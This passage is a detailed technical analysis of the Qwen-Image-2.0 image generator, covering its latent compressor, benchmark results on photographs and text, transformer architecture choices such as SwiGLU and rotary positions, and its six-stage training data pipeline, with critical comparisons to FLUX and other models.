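The first term is the average absolute difference between the original and rebuilt pixel values. Used alone, it tends to favour blur, because a blurred guess is never very far from the original values. The second, a perceptual loss called LPIPS, compares the two images using the internal features of a trained vision network, which respond to edges and textures more like a person would. While building the first Qwen-Image, the team found that a suitable balance between these two terms reduced the grid patterns that compressors often leave on repetitive textures such as bushes. The third term arranges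 the latent in a way that helps the transformer. The numbers $a$ and $b$ weight the last two terms.

The compressor's training leaves out two common loss terms. One is the adversarial loss, which most compressors of this kind use. It relies on a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones. The compressor scores better when the discriminator classifies its images as real, which pushes the output towards sharper detail. The team had already dropped this loss for the first Qwen-Image, because the discriminator no longer gave useful guidance once the rebuilt images were good enough. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* calls the loss "largely redundant" in large-scale training, and the team removed it to make training more stable. The "recent findings" cited in support are the team's own, from 2025. Neither report includes scores for the same compressor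 trained with and without a discriminator, so other developers have to rely on the team's experience.

The other missing term gave the variational autoencoder its name. In a standard VAE, the encoder predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each number in the latent, and training adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

which is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ and grows as the prediction moves away from those values. The penalty pulls all latents towards the same bell curve, which makes them tidier but limits how much they can store.

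The team removed the KL penalty from the companion series because the penalty made rebuilt images less accurate and competed with the alignment term, whose targets do not follow a bell curve. Using both leaves the latents poorly aligned, and the transformer learns more slowly. Without the penalty, the compressor is barely "variational", although the team keeps the usual name.

### Semantic alignment

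A compressor trained only to rebuild images can use any code its decoder can turn back into the image. It might give two patches of the same brick wall very different numbers, and the decoder would still draw both correctly. The transformer would then have to learn the code's irregularities as well as what walls look like. Adding channels makes this worse because it gives the compressor more ways to encode the same image.

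Semantic alignment restricts that freedom. The Qwen team took the idea from VA-VAE, a compressor from 2025, and uses a trained vision model as a guide to which parts of an image belong together. In the companion report, that model is DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels. DINOv2 divides an image into a grid of patches and produces a list of features for each one. Patches with similar content tend to have similar lists. The team also tried DINOv3 and two other vision models, and found that DINOv2 helped generation most. They use features from a middle layer because these form smoother maps than the final layer's features and are easier for the compressor to match. Mixing several layers added noise.

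Let $z_p$ be the 64 numbers at position $p$ of the latent and $f_p$ the DINOv2 features there. A trainable matrix $W$ converts $z_p$ into a list $z'_p = W z_p$ of the same length as $f_p$. The program then compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. With $N$ positions, the first part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{mcos} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \cos(z'_p, f_p) - m_{cos}\big)$$

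ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a position incurs no penalty once its similarity is within the margin $m_{cos}$ of perfect. The second part compares pairs of positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mdms} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p}\sum_{q} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\,|\cos(z'_p, z'_q) - \cos(f_p, f_q)| - m_{dist}\big)$$

If two patches of sky have similar DINOv2 features, they should also have similar latent features, and a patch of sky and a face should differ by about as much in both. The alignment loss is the sum of the two parts.

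The margins let the team change how strict the alignment is. Suppose the latent at one position has a similarity of 0.7 with its DINOv2 features. With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 1 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2, and training pushes the latent closer to DINOv2. With a margin of 0.4, the penalty is zero, so the latent can encode details that DINOv2 mostly ignores, such as the exact edge of a letter.

Training starts with narrow margins, which keep alignment strong, and widens them later. The team found that strong early alignment was essential for a latent the transformer can learn easily, and that relaxing it later gave more accurate images. This is plausible because the latent's overall organisation forms early and may survive when alignment is relaxed. But the team publishes neither the margins nor a comparison with alignment that stays strict or starts loose, so readers can't tell from its reports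 how much the schedule contributes.

### Accuracy on photographs and text

The team's two reports describe slightly different compressors. The one inside Qwen-Image-2.0 is an "intermediate variant" of the series in the companion report, according to a footnote there. Both have the f16c64 shape, but their parameter counts and scores differ. The main report contains only reconstruction tests, which compare an original image with its encoded and decoded version. All the results on reading text and on generation come from the companion series.

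The usual measure of reconstruction is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt values, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A rise of 3 decibels halves the squared error. A second measure, SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for a perfect copy.

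On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, the compressor in Qwen-Image-2.0 has a PSNR of 33.42, the same as the old compressor. This corresponds to a typical error of about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. Its SSIM is slightly higher, at 0.9225 against 0.9159. Both latents hold the same amount of data, so these results mainly show that the new latent shape does not reduce quality on ordinary photographs.

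The new compressor does worse than the old one on the team's internal text images. Its PSNR is 32.81, compared with 36.63 for the old one, so the squared error is about 2.4 times as large. SSIM also fell slightly, from 0.9839 to 0.9795. The team does not comment on the decline. It writes that the new compressor leads on every measure among those with 16-fold compression, and its table supports this. The best rival in that group, from the video model Step-Video-T2V, has the same f16c64 shape and a PSNR of 31.54 on ImageNet and 29.62 on text.

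The table does not include the compressor of FLUX.2-dev, which Black Forest Labs released in 2025. In the companion report, the Qwen team lists it as f16c128 with an ImageNet PSNR of 34.34. That is nearly a decibel above the compressor in Qwen-Image-2.0, but it ought to be better because it has twice the channels and so keeps twice the data. The team's own f16c128 compressor reaches 35.90, and the f16c64 version of that compressor reaches 32.72, slightly below the intermediate variant.

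The FLUX.2 entry also shows a weakness in ranking compressors by class. The FLUX.2 compressor divides each side of the image by 8 and stores 32 channels. Black Forest Labs explains that it then groups the latent's positions two by two, which gives each token 128 channels, and only this grouping makes the entry "f16c128". If the first Qwen-Image were counted the same way, its compressor would also be f16c64, and its 36.63 on text would lead the class.

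PSNR scores from different laboratories are not comparable either. Black Forest Labs measured 31.46 for FLUX.2 and 31.13 for FLUX.1, a gap of 0.33 decibels. The Qwen team measured 34.34 and 32.84, a gap of 1.50. Both groups used the ImageNet validation images, so the difference may come from how they prepared the images, such as how they cropped or resized them. A lead of half a decibel in one developer's table is therefore weak evidence of a better compressor.

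### Testing whether text is still readable

PSNR is a poor measure of how accurately text is reconstructed, because a single wrong stroke changes very few pixels. If the compressor turns "orange" into "orango", PSNR falls by less than half a decibel, even though one letter in six is wrong. The team therefore built OmniDoc-TokenBench, a test that scores text by character.

The images come from OmniDocBench, an existing collection of documents. The team cropped a corner of each block of text and resized it to 256 by 256 pixels, with Chinese characters about 16 pixels across and English ones about 10. It kept crops with roughly 200 to 600 recognised characters, removed near-duplicates and checked the rest by eye. This left about 3,000 images from nine kinds of document, including textbooks, exam papers, newspapers, financial reports and notes.

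An OCR program reads each original image and its rebuilt version. The score, called normalised edit distance (NED), depends on how many single-character changes would turn one reading into the other:

$$\mathrm{NED} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{d(s_i, \hat{s}_i)}{\max(|s_i|, |\hat{s}_i|)}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $s_i$ is the text read from original $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ is the text read from its copy, $d$ is the number of changes, and the vertical bars denote length. Despite the name, higher is better, and 1 means the readings are identical. For "orange" and "orango", the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

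Comparing with the OCR reading of the original, rather than with the true text, is sensible because OCR confuses "rn" with "m" even on clean images, and such errors should not count against the compressor. But the method misses a malformed stroke if the OCR program still recognises the character, whereas a reader of Chinese might notice it at once.

The f16c64 compressor scores 0.9244, or about 30 changes in a crop with 400 characters. The old Qwen-Image compressor scores 0.9073 (about 37 changes), and the one in FLUX.1-dev scores 0.9546 (about 18). All three latents hold the same amount of data, so the new compressor preserves text better than its predecessor but clearly worse than FLUX.1-dev's. The f16c128 version scores 0.9617 (about 15 changes). The team describes it as the first 16-fold compressor to preserve text better than 8-fold ones, which is correct by the team's own measurements,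 but its latent holds twice as much data as the other three.

The principle that the total amount of data matters most holds well at the other extreme. NVIDIA's Cosmos f8c16 compressor scores 0.9033, while the f16c16 version, which keeps a quarter as much data, scores 0.1547 and leaves text almost unreadable.

These results make the decline on the team's internal text images harder to interpret. The old compressor beat FLUX.1-dev's by almost 4 decibels on those images, but on OmniDoc-TokenBench it trails by 1.3, with a PSNR of 24.94 against 26.24. The new f16c64 compressor also beats the old one there, with 26.00. The old decoder may have specialised in the kind of page found in the internal collection. If so, its 36.63 on that collection overstated its general ability with text, and the new compressor may have lost less than the fall to 32.81 suggests. Running the intermediate variant on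 OmniDoc-TokenBench would settle this, but the team gives no score for it.

In finished 2K images, the compressor probably isn't the main obstacle to correct text. If 1,000 characters from a user's prompt fill half of a 2048 by 2048 image, each gets a square about 46 pixels wide, nearly three times the width of the Chinese characters in the test. The compressor is more likely to damage small print, chart labels and text in lower-resolution images. Editing is also riskier, because when someone uploads a scanned page and asks for a different background, all the text passes through the encoder and decoder, including everything the user wanted to keep. Black Forest Labs gives the same reason for quadrupling the amount of data in the FLUX.1 latent compared with the older Stable Diffusion compressor.

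### How well a model learns to generate the latents

To measure diffusability, the team trained a separate SiT-XL transformer on the latents of each of many compressors and compared the images the transformers generated. Each was trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels for 80 epochs, or passes through the training data. The team did not use classifier-free guidance, because latents with more channels often need a stronger setting and using the same setting for all would have favoured some compressors.

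The score is the generation FID (gFID). A vision network converts large sets of generated and real images into features, and the formula compares their means, $\mu_g$ and $\mu_r$, and their covariance matrices, $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_r$, which describe how the features vary together:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

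A lower score means the generated images, taken together, resemble the real ones more closely. The table shows this score alongside the team's two tests of accuracy. VTP and RAE are compressors built on vision transformers, and RAE uses the features of an existing vision model directly as its latent.

| Compressor | Shape | gFID (lower is better) | ImageNet PSNR | NED on small text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
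| VTP-Large | f16c64 | 5.25 | 26.88 | 0.4170 |
| VA-VAE | f16c32 | 6.03 | 27.75 | 0.3488 |
| RAE with DINOv2 | f16c768 | 6.64 | 19.24 | 0.0392 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f16c64 | 9.52 | 32.72 | 0.9244 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f16c128 | 10.29 | 35.90 | 0.9617 |
| FLUX.2-dev | f16c128 | 10.61 | 34.34 | 0.9535 |
| First Qwen-Image | f8c16 | 17.68 | 33.42 | 0.9073 |
| FLUX.1-dev | f8c16 | 25.41 | 32.84 | 0.9546 |
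| Step-Video-T2V | f16c64 | 33.53 | 31.54 | 0.8838 |

The most useful comparison is between the new f16c64 compressor and the one in the first Qwen-Image. With the grouping used in this test, both give the transformer 256 tokens of 64 numbers each, and they rebuild photographs about equally well. But the transformer's gFID is 9.52 with the new latents and 17.68 with the old, so the improvement must come from how the latents arrange the information. FLUX.1-dev and Step-Video-T2V provide the same number of tokens and values and do much worse. This comparison is the strongest evidence in either report that the new compressor is an advance, and it does not depend on using fewer tokens.

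The team attributes the result mainly to semantic alignment and its schedule, but it changed the network, the data and the loss at the same time, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Results from Black Forest Labs offer some outside support. The FLUX.1 latent, which holds four times as much data as Stable Diffusion's, reproduced images more accurately but was harder to learn, with a gFID of 10.13 against 7.73. FLUX.2 doubled the size of FLUX.1's latent and added semantic guidance, and its gFID fell to 3.70. A larger latent had made learning harder in the earlier comparison, so the guidance is the likelier cause of the improvement.

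The two companies' gFID scores differ, as their PSNR scores do, because they ran different tests. Black Forest Labs tried many settings for how much noise to add during training and found that each compressor needed its own. The Qwen team used the same default settings for all of them, which may have suited some compressors better than others. Even so, in both tests RAE scored better than FLUX.2 and FLUX.2 scored much better than FLUX.1, so the broad order seems sound.

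The Qwen team overstates its results when it writes that its compressors "consistently" outperform existing high-compression ones in generation and resolve the three-way trade-off. VA-VAE, the source of its alignment method, generates better, with a gFID of 6.03, but has about three times the squared error on photographs, and OCR misreads roughly two thirds of its small text. RAE preserves almost no text. The Qwen team gave up some ease of learning to keep letters and faces intact, which is a reasonable choice for a product that makes slides and edits photographs, but the trade-off remains. It also appears within the team's own series, where f16c128 reconstructs images much better than f16c64 but is slightly harder to learn.

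ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 pixels are also very different from a 2K poster with a thousand characters. The team cites Qwen-Image-2.0 itself as proof that its latents work at full scale. The model is evidence that a large transformer can learn from latents of this kind, but the team did not train a second Qwen-Image-2.0 with the old compressor, so we can't tell how much the new latents helped.

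## The text encoder and the image transformer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a cat on a sofa and asks for a red scarf around its neck. Qwen3-VL, the condition encoder, reads both the photograph and the instruction. It produces a list of features for each patch of the picture and each token of the text. The compressor's encoder separately turns the photograph into a latent. The program then discards Qwen3-VL's features for the picture and puts the latent in their place. In the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, the team writes the result as

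$$h = \mathrm{Concat}(\mathcal{E}_x, h_y)$$

where $\mathcal{E}_x$ is the latent of the uploaded picture $x$, $h_y$ is the list of features for the text $y$, and Concat joins the two into one sequence.

The formula leaves out the noisy latent that will become the new picture, which the sequence must also contain. In the first Qwen-Image, that latent sat next to the latent of the source picture. The formula also leaves out a conversion step, which the model needs because image and text tokens start with different lengths. For the first Qwen-Image, Hugging Face lists 64 numbers for each image token and 3,584 for each text token, and the transformer converts both to 3,072.

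Only the new picture's latent changes from step to step, while the cat photograph's latent stays clean throughout. Qwen3-VL needs to run only once per request, because neither the photograph nor the instruction changes between steps.

Generating an image from text alone works the same way but without a source latent, so the sequence contains only noise and text. If a request includes several pictures, the sequence contains a source latent for each. In one demonstration, the user supplies separate pictures of a cat and a hat and asks for the hat on the cat's head, with a carrot and a tissue in front.

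### What happens to Qwen3-VL's view of the picture

The text features can still convey what the picture shows after the picture features are discarded. Qwen3-VL is a language model, so it computes each token's features from that token and the ones before it. If the picture comes before the instruction, as it did in the first Qwen-Image, the features for "cat" in the instruction reflect the cat in the photograph. The latent preserves the picture's exact appearance.

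The first Qwen-Image's transformer received the picture features from Qwen2.5-VL along with the instruction, and the picture's latent along with the noise. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* says the features helped the model follow instructions, while the latent helped it preserve details and structure. Qwen-Image-2.0 no longer gives the transformer the picture features. The team doesn't explain the change or compare the two designs, but Qwen3-VL's text features may now carry enough of the same information, and a shorter sequence saves computation.

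### Attention across text and pictures

A transformer consists of a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward block processes each token separately. For attention, the layer multiplies each token's numbers by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key and uses the results to mix the values:

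$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer runs this computation in several parallel "heads", each with its own matrices.

Suppose a noisy token near the cat's neck scores 2 with the word "scarf", 1 with the same spot in the photograph, and 0 with the sofa. Softmax gives these three tokens weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the noisy token takes most of its new information from "scarf". The text tokens also attend to the pictures, so their features change from layer to layer.

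Very large scores make this mixing rigid. If the same three scores were 20, 10 and 0, "scarf" would get more than 99.99 per cent of the weight. Small changes to the scores would then barely affect the result, so training could hardly correct them. Qwen-Image-2.0 prevents this by applying RMSNorm to the queries and keys, as its predecessor did:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(q) = g \odot \frac{q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

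where $g$ is a learned list of scales and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. With every scale at 1, the queries (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.85, 1.13). For heads of 128 numbers, as in the first Qwen-Image, no score could then exceed about 11.3. The other normalisation layers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average.

### Positions for text and images

Attention alone takes no account of order or place, so the model needs a position code. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$,

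$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^\top(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q^\top R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

where $R$ rotates a pair by the angle given and $\theta$ is the angle per position. The score depends on position only through the distance $n-m$. An image token needs a row and a column, so part of each query encodes one and part the other.

Text has only one dimension, so a shared code must fit it into the grid somehow. Seedream 3.0, an image model from ByteDance, treats text as a single row. The Qwen team objected that the text then shares a row with part of the image, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Its own method, Multimodal Scalable RoPE (MSRoPE), counts image positions from the centre and places the text along the diagonal. Here is an example with a 3-by-3 image and two words:

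| Row \ column | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | image | image | image | | |
| **0** | image | image | image | | |
| **1** | image | image | image | | |
| **2** | | | | "red" | |
| **3** | | | | | "scarf" |

No word shares a row or column with the image. Moving from one word to the next always adds 1 to both coordinates, so the position code works as ordinary one-dimensional RoPE for text. Counting from the centre helps when training moves to larger images, because the central positions keep their codes and new positions are added around the edge.

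For editing, the first Qwen-Image added a third coordinate, the "frame", to tell the pictures apart. A spot on the cat's ear has the same row and column in the photograph and the new picture, and only the frame differs. This should make it easy for the model to learn to copy unchanged areas. Modular's *pipelines.architectures.qwen_image*, the documentation for software that runs the first model, lists a split of 16, 56 and 56 for the 128 numbers in each head, which corresponds to frame, row and column. The team says Qwen-Image-2.0 also uses MSRoPE, but it does not describe the frame coordinate again.

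### Modulation without an added term

The transformer also has to know how much noise remains, so a small network turns the noise level $t$ into numbers that adjust the features in each layer. This is called modulation, and its usual form is

$$h' = \alpha h + \beta$$

Qwen-Image-2.0 uses only

$$h' = \alpha h$$

If a feature is 2, $\alpha$ is 1.5 and $\beta$ is 1, the usual form gives 4 and the new one gives 3. If the feature is 0, the usual form gives 1 and the new one gives 0. The noise level can therefore strengthen or weaken a feature but cannot add one that is absent. The team lists this among the changes that stabilise joint training on text and images, but shows no run with $\beta$ for comparison.

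The change saves weights. The first Qwen-Image had 60 layers, 24 heads and a feed-forward block with 12,288 intermediate values. By this section's arithmetic, its attention and feed-forward matrices have about 13.6 billion parameters. In a standard MMDiT, the modulation network produces six lists of numbers for each kind of token in each layer, which would add another 6.8 billion. The total of 20.4 billion is close to the published 20 billion. Two of the six lists are the $\beta$ terms, so removing them from the old model would have saved about 2.3 billion parameters.

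### SwiGLU

A traditional feed-forward block multiplies a token's features by a matrix, passes each result through a curved function such as GELU, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU replaces the first two operations with a product of two projections:

$$h = \Phi_1(x) \otimes \mathrm{SiLU}(\Phi_2(x)), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are learned linear projections, and $\otimes$ multiplies matching entries. SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input $z$ for large positive ones, so the second projection acts as a gate on the first. When the second projection gives −10, SiLU returns about −0.0005, and the first projection's value is multiplied by almost zero. When it gives 4, SiLU returns 3.93, so a value of 4 from the first projection becomes 15.7.

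The team says that joint training on text and images can produce excessively large activations (the numbers that pass between layers), "leading to premature neuron saturation". A neuron saturates when its output stops responding to changes in its input. Its gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, is then close to zero, so the neuron learns very little. The team says it introduced SwiGLU to alleviate this problem.

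The formula gives little reason to expect SwiGLU to help. GELU and SiLU have nearly the same shape, and both are flat only for very negative inputs. With SwiGLU, a strongly negative gate blocks the gradient to both projections, so these neurons can saturate too. SwiGLU also produces larger activations than GELU for large positive inputs. If both projections give 40, SwiGLU returns 1,600, while GELU returns 40 for an input of 40.

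### Massive activations in language models

The team cites *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) on the problem of large activations. Sun and colleagues define an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest reached 2,622 against a median of 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations they examined in one layer were massive. These were always in the same two channels and belonged to the first token and the first full stop or line break.

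Setting these few numbers to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that the model uses them as constants. LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have these large activations, which reach 7,100 in Mixtral, even though they already use SwiGLU. The paper is therefore weak evidence for SwiGLU as a remedy.

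In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (2024), Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues identified SwiGLU as a source of the trouble. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model in FP8, which saves computation by storing each number in 8 bits but covers a narrow range. Training broke down after about 200 billion tokens. In the channels responsible, the weights of the two SwiGLU projections had grown and become nearly identical. This made each channel's output close to the square of its input, so a tenfold larger input gave a hundredfold larger output. Keeping only the SwiGLU output in a 16-bit format prevented the breakdown. Training the same model entirely in the 16-bit format also avoided it, so the failure came from the combination of SwiGLU and FP8. The Qwen team does not state which number format it used.

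*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, standard normalisation | 3,818 | 10.1 |
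| GELU | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Linear layer in place of the feed-forward block | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention layers only | 637 | 10.8 |
| SwiGLU, extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| SwiGLU, the same, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |

Replacing GELU with SwiGLU increased the largest activation by 13 per cent, while changing the normalisation reduced it by 86 to 98 per cent without making the model worse. Qwen-Image-2.0 also normalises queries and keys but keeps LayerNorm elsewhere, so it does not match the design in the last row. If its activations did become smaller, normalisation is more likely to be the cause than SwiGLU.

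Other evidence from language models mostly agrees. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found massive activations in models with and without gated blocks such as SwiGLU. They found none in OLMo-2-7B, which has gated blocks, so SwiGLU does not always produce them. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that gated blocks in general, and normalisation placed before each block, amplify extreme values. Some developers now try to limit the effect. *PowLU* (2026) proposes a replacement for SwiGLU that grows more slowly, while *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a language model, favours clipping large activations directly.

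### Massive activations in image models

Image transformers may behave differently from language models. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*. The large values appeared in a few fixed channels, as in language models, but across all image tokens instead of a few. In Stable Diffusion 3, they were near 150 across 1,000 different prompts and grew as the noise decreased.

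Gan and colleagues traced the pattern to modulation, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a factor that depends mainly on the noise level. The channel with the largest factor also had the largest activations. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports the same link between factors and activations. The Qwen-Image-2.0 team removed modulation's added term $\beta$ but kept the multiplication, so if its transformer works like Stable Diffusion 3's, it still has the part of modulation that produces large activations.

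The first Qwen-Image had channels with unusually large values. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues tested it and four other image models in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026). Setting the largest channels to zero in every layer and at every step sharply reduced image quality, while doing the same to an equal number of small channels had little effect. Quality fell more when they zeroed channels in the image tokens than in the text tokens.

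The two studies disagree about what the large channels do. When Gan and colleagues removed them in a single layer, the subject and layout remained but textures, eyes and hair got much worse. They concluded that these channels produce fine detail and have little to do with meaning. Turri and colleagues copied the largest channels from one generation into another, found that the picture shifted towards the first generation's prompt, and concluded that the channels also carry meaning. Their method selects a fixed number of the largest channels, which may include some that are not massive by the usual definition. In both studies, though, the finished models needed these channels, so large activations are not simply a fault to remove.

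FLUX.2-klein, one of the models Turri and colleagues tested, also uses SwiGLU and was just as dependent on its largest channels. This is weak evidence about Qwen-Image-2.0, since the two models differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train two small versions of Qwen-Image-2.0, one with GELU and one with SwiGLU, and compare their largest activations. The team reports no such test or any activation measurements. SwiGLU may well have improved the model, as many language-model developers have found it worthwhile, but the published evidence does not support the team's explanation.

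### The size of the model

The May report does not give the transformer's number of layers, width or parameter count, or say which size of Qwen3-VL the model uses. The figure of 7 billion parameters comes from The Decoder's coverage of the February launch. PixVerse, a company that offers AI image and video tools, describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL encoder and a 7-billion-parameter "Diffusion Decoder" on its page *Qwen-Image-2.0*, though it is a weak source for another company's design. If that is right, the 7 billion covers only the image transformer, and the two networks together have about 15 billion parameters, compared with 27 billion for the same two parts of the first Qwen-Image.

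Part of the reduction may come from sharing weights. The first Qwen-Image was a "double-stream" model, with one set of weights for text tokens and another for image tokens, and the two kinds of token interacted only in attention. The team still calls the new network an MMDiT, a name that usually implies separate weights, but it also describes a "unified stream" and a "shared transformer backbone", which suggests that both kinds of token now use the same weights. Sharing them would have cut the old model from about 20 billion parameters to 10 billion, and removing $\beta$ would have brought it to about 9 billion. Making the network somewhat narrower or shallower would then bring it to 7 billion.

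If so, the new model needs much less storage, but not much less computation per token. In the old model, each token passed through only its own set of weights, about 6.8 billion parameters, and the modulation network ran once per step instead of once per token. A 7-billion-parameter model with shared weights would use more than 5 billion parameters for each token. Any gain in speed would then have to come mostly from processing fewer tokens or taking fewer steps.

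## Training data and training schedule

The team trained the transformer on captioned pictures for generation. For editing, each training example consisted of one or more source pictures, an instruction and the picture that should result.

The training images for generation include photographs, graphic design, art and synthetic images. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* highlights slides and posters because the model learns about layout from them. Editing examples with a single source image include changing an object's attributes, replacing a background, changing the style, editing text and restoring damaged images. Examples with several source images train the model to keep a person or object recognisable in a new scene, apply one image's style to another, and merge parts of different images.

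Editing examples are harder to collect, since the web has plenty of captioned pictures but few before-and-after pairs with an instruction attached. They can also teach the model to make unrequested changes, for example if the instruction is to add a red scarf to a cat but the sofa also looks slightly different in the second picture. The team lists "reliable source-target consistency" among its three principles for collecting data, but doesn't explain how it checked for it. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), from another team, describes training an evaluation model on 100,000 annotated samples, then using it to score more than 100 million editing examples for picture quality and for how well the result matches the instruction.

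### Four kinds of caption

The team wrote separate captioning schemes for different kinds of images. Here is an invented example of how each might describe the same slide, a diagram of the water cycle.

| Kind | Possible caption |
|---|---|
| General | A white slide titled "The water cycle" shows three blue boxes arranged in a triangle, with arrows running between them. |
| Text | "The water cycle" is at the top in large black letters. The boxes read "Cloud" (top), "River" (right) and "Sea" (left). The arrows have the labels "rain", "flow" and "evaporation". |
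| Knowledge | The slide explains how water circulates between the sea, the air and the land. The Sun's heat drives the evaporation. |
| Structured | Cloud → rain → River; River → flow → Sea; Sea → evaporation → Cloud. All three are blue boxes. |

The team produced general captions, which suit any picture, in several languages and at various lengths. Text captions focus on exact wording and layout. Structured captions are for diagrams and flowcharts. A general caption is adequate for a diagram with a few boxes, but when there are dozens, the only practical way to record which arrow goes where is to list the connections.

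Knowledge captions add information that isn't visible, such as the Sun in this example. This is useful because users often ask for things by name, and a model can draw a famous tower from its name only if training linked the name to the tower's appearance. For the first Qwen-Image, the team kept some of the original website captions because they contained the names of plants and cartoon characters that a captioning model might not recognise.

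Added facts can also be wrong, and a wrong name in a caption can train the model to link that name to the wrong thing. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), which covers an openly documented image generator, describes the more cautious approach of captioning from the image alone, then checking the captions and removing any that invent objects or misread text. It names the Qwen models used for both steps. The Qwen team doesn't name the model that captioned its data, or say where the extra facts in its knowledge captions came from.

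### Six data stages

The team prepared the data in six stages, raising the resolution from 256 to 2,048 pixels.

| Stage | Resolution in pixels | New data | Filters applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | Pictures with captions | Broken files, resolution, duplicates, offensive content, rotation, entropy, match between caption and picture, caption length |
| 2 | 256 | Editing examples | None described |
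| 3 | 512 | Synthetic data | None described |
| 4 | 512 and 1,024 | Larger pictures | Resolution, image quality, aesthetics, compression damage |
| 5 | 512, 1,024 and 2,048 | 2K pictures | Resolution |
| 6 | 512, 1,024 and 2,048 | A refined selection for fine-tuning | Earlier filters again, with stricter thresholds |

Most of the filters in the first stage are simple, but two of them could affect text-heavy pictures. The entropy filter removes pictures with abnormally little or abnormally much information. A common way to measure this is

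$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with brightness $i$. A blank page scores 0, and a picture that uses all 256 brightness values equally scores 8. A page that is 95 per cent white and 5 per cent black scores only 0.29, so a strict lower limit would remove plain pages of text along with the blank ones.

The caption filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The original CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so unless the team used a version with a higher limit, the filter could not check most of a long caption. A model needs long captions to learn to follow prompts of 1,000 tokens.

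The effect of these filters depends on their thresholds, which the team does not publish. *LLaDA-Image* gives exact thresholds, including a minimum file size of 0.15 bytes per pixel. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes another generation and editing model, reports that filtering and other preparation reduced about 10 billion raw pairs to 1.3 billion. It also lists thresholds that become stricter at each stage.

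According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the team removed pictures with very dense or very small text from the first model's data because they were hard to caption and hard to draw legibly. The filters listed for Qwen-Image-2.0 don't include this one, which makes sense for a model that has to produce full slides. But the list may be incomplete, since it also omits the old filter for watermarks and QR codes, and the team probably still wanted to keep those out.

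The later stages keep smaller pictures in the mixture instead of moving entirely to 2K. While training the first Qwen-Image, the team found that using only pictures of at least 1,328 pixels would have discarded much of the data and distorted the balance of subjects. A minimum of 2,048 pixels would be even more restrictive.

The team adds synthetic data at 512 pixels but does not define it. For the first Qwen-Image, the term meant text drawn by a program. The program set paragraphs on plain backgrounds, discarding any paragraph that contained a character missing from the font. It also placed text on paper or wooden boards in photographs, and replaced the wording in templates for slides and app screens. The team then excluded pictures made by other AI models because of their visual flaws and distorted lettering. The new report doesn't repeat this exclusion, so the synthetic data for Qwen-Image-2.0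 may include such pictures.

### Three training phases

The team divides training into pre-training, continual pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The report doesn't state which data stages belong to which phase, but only one arrangement fits their resolutions.

| | Pre-training | Continual pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stages | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 | 6 |
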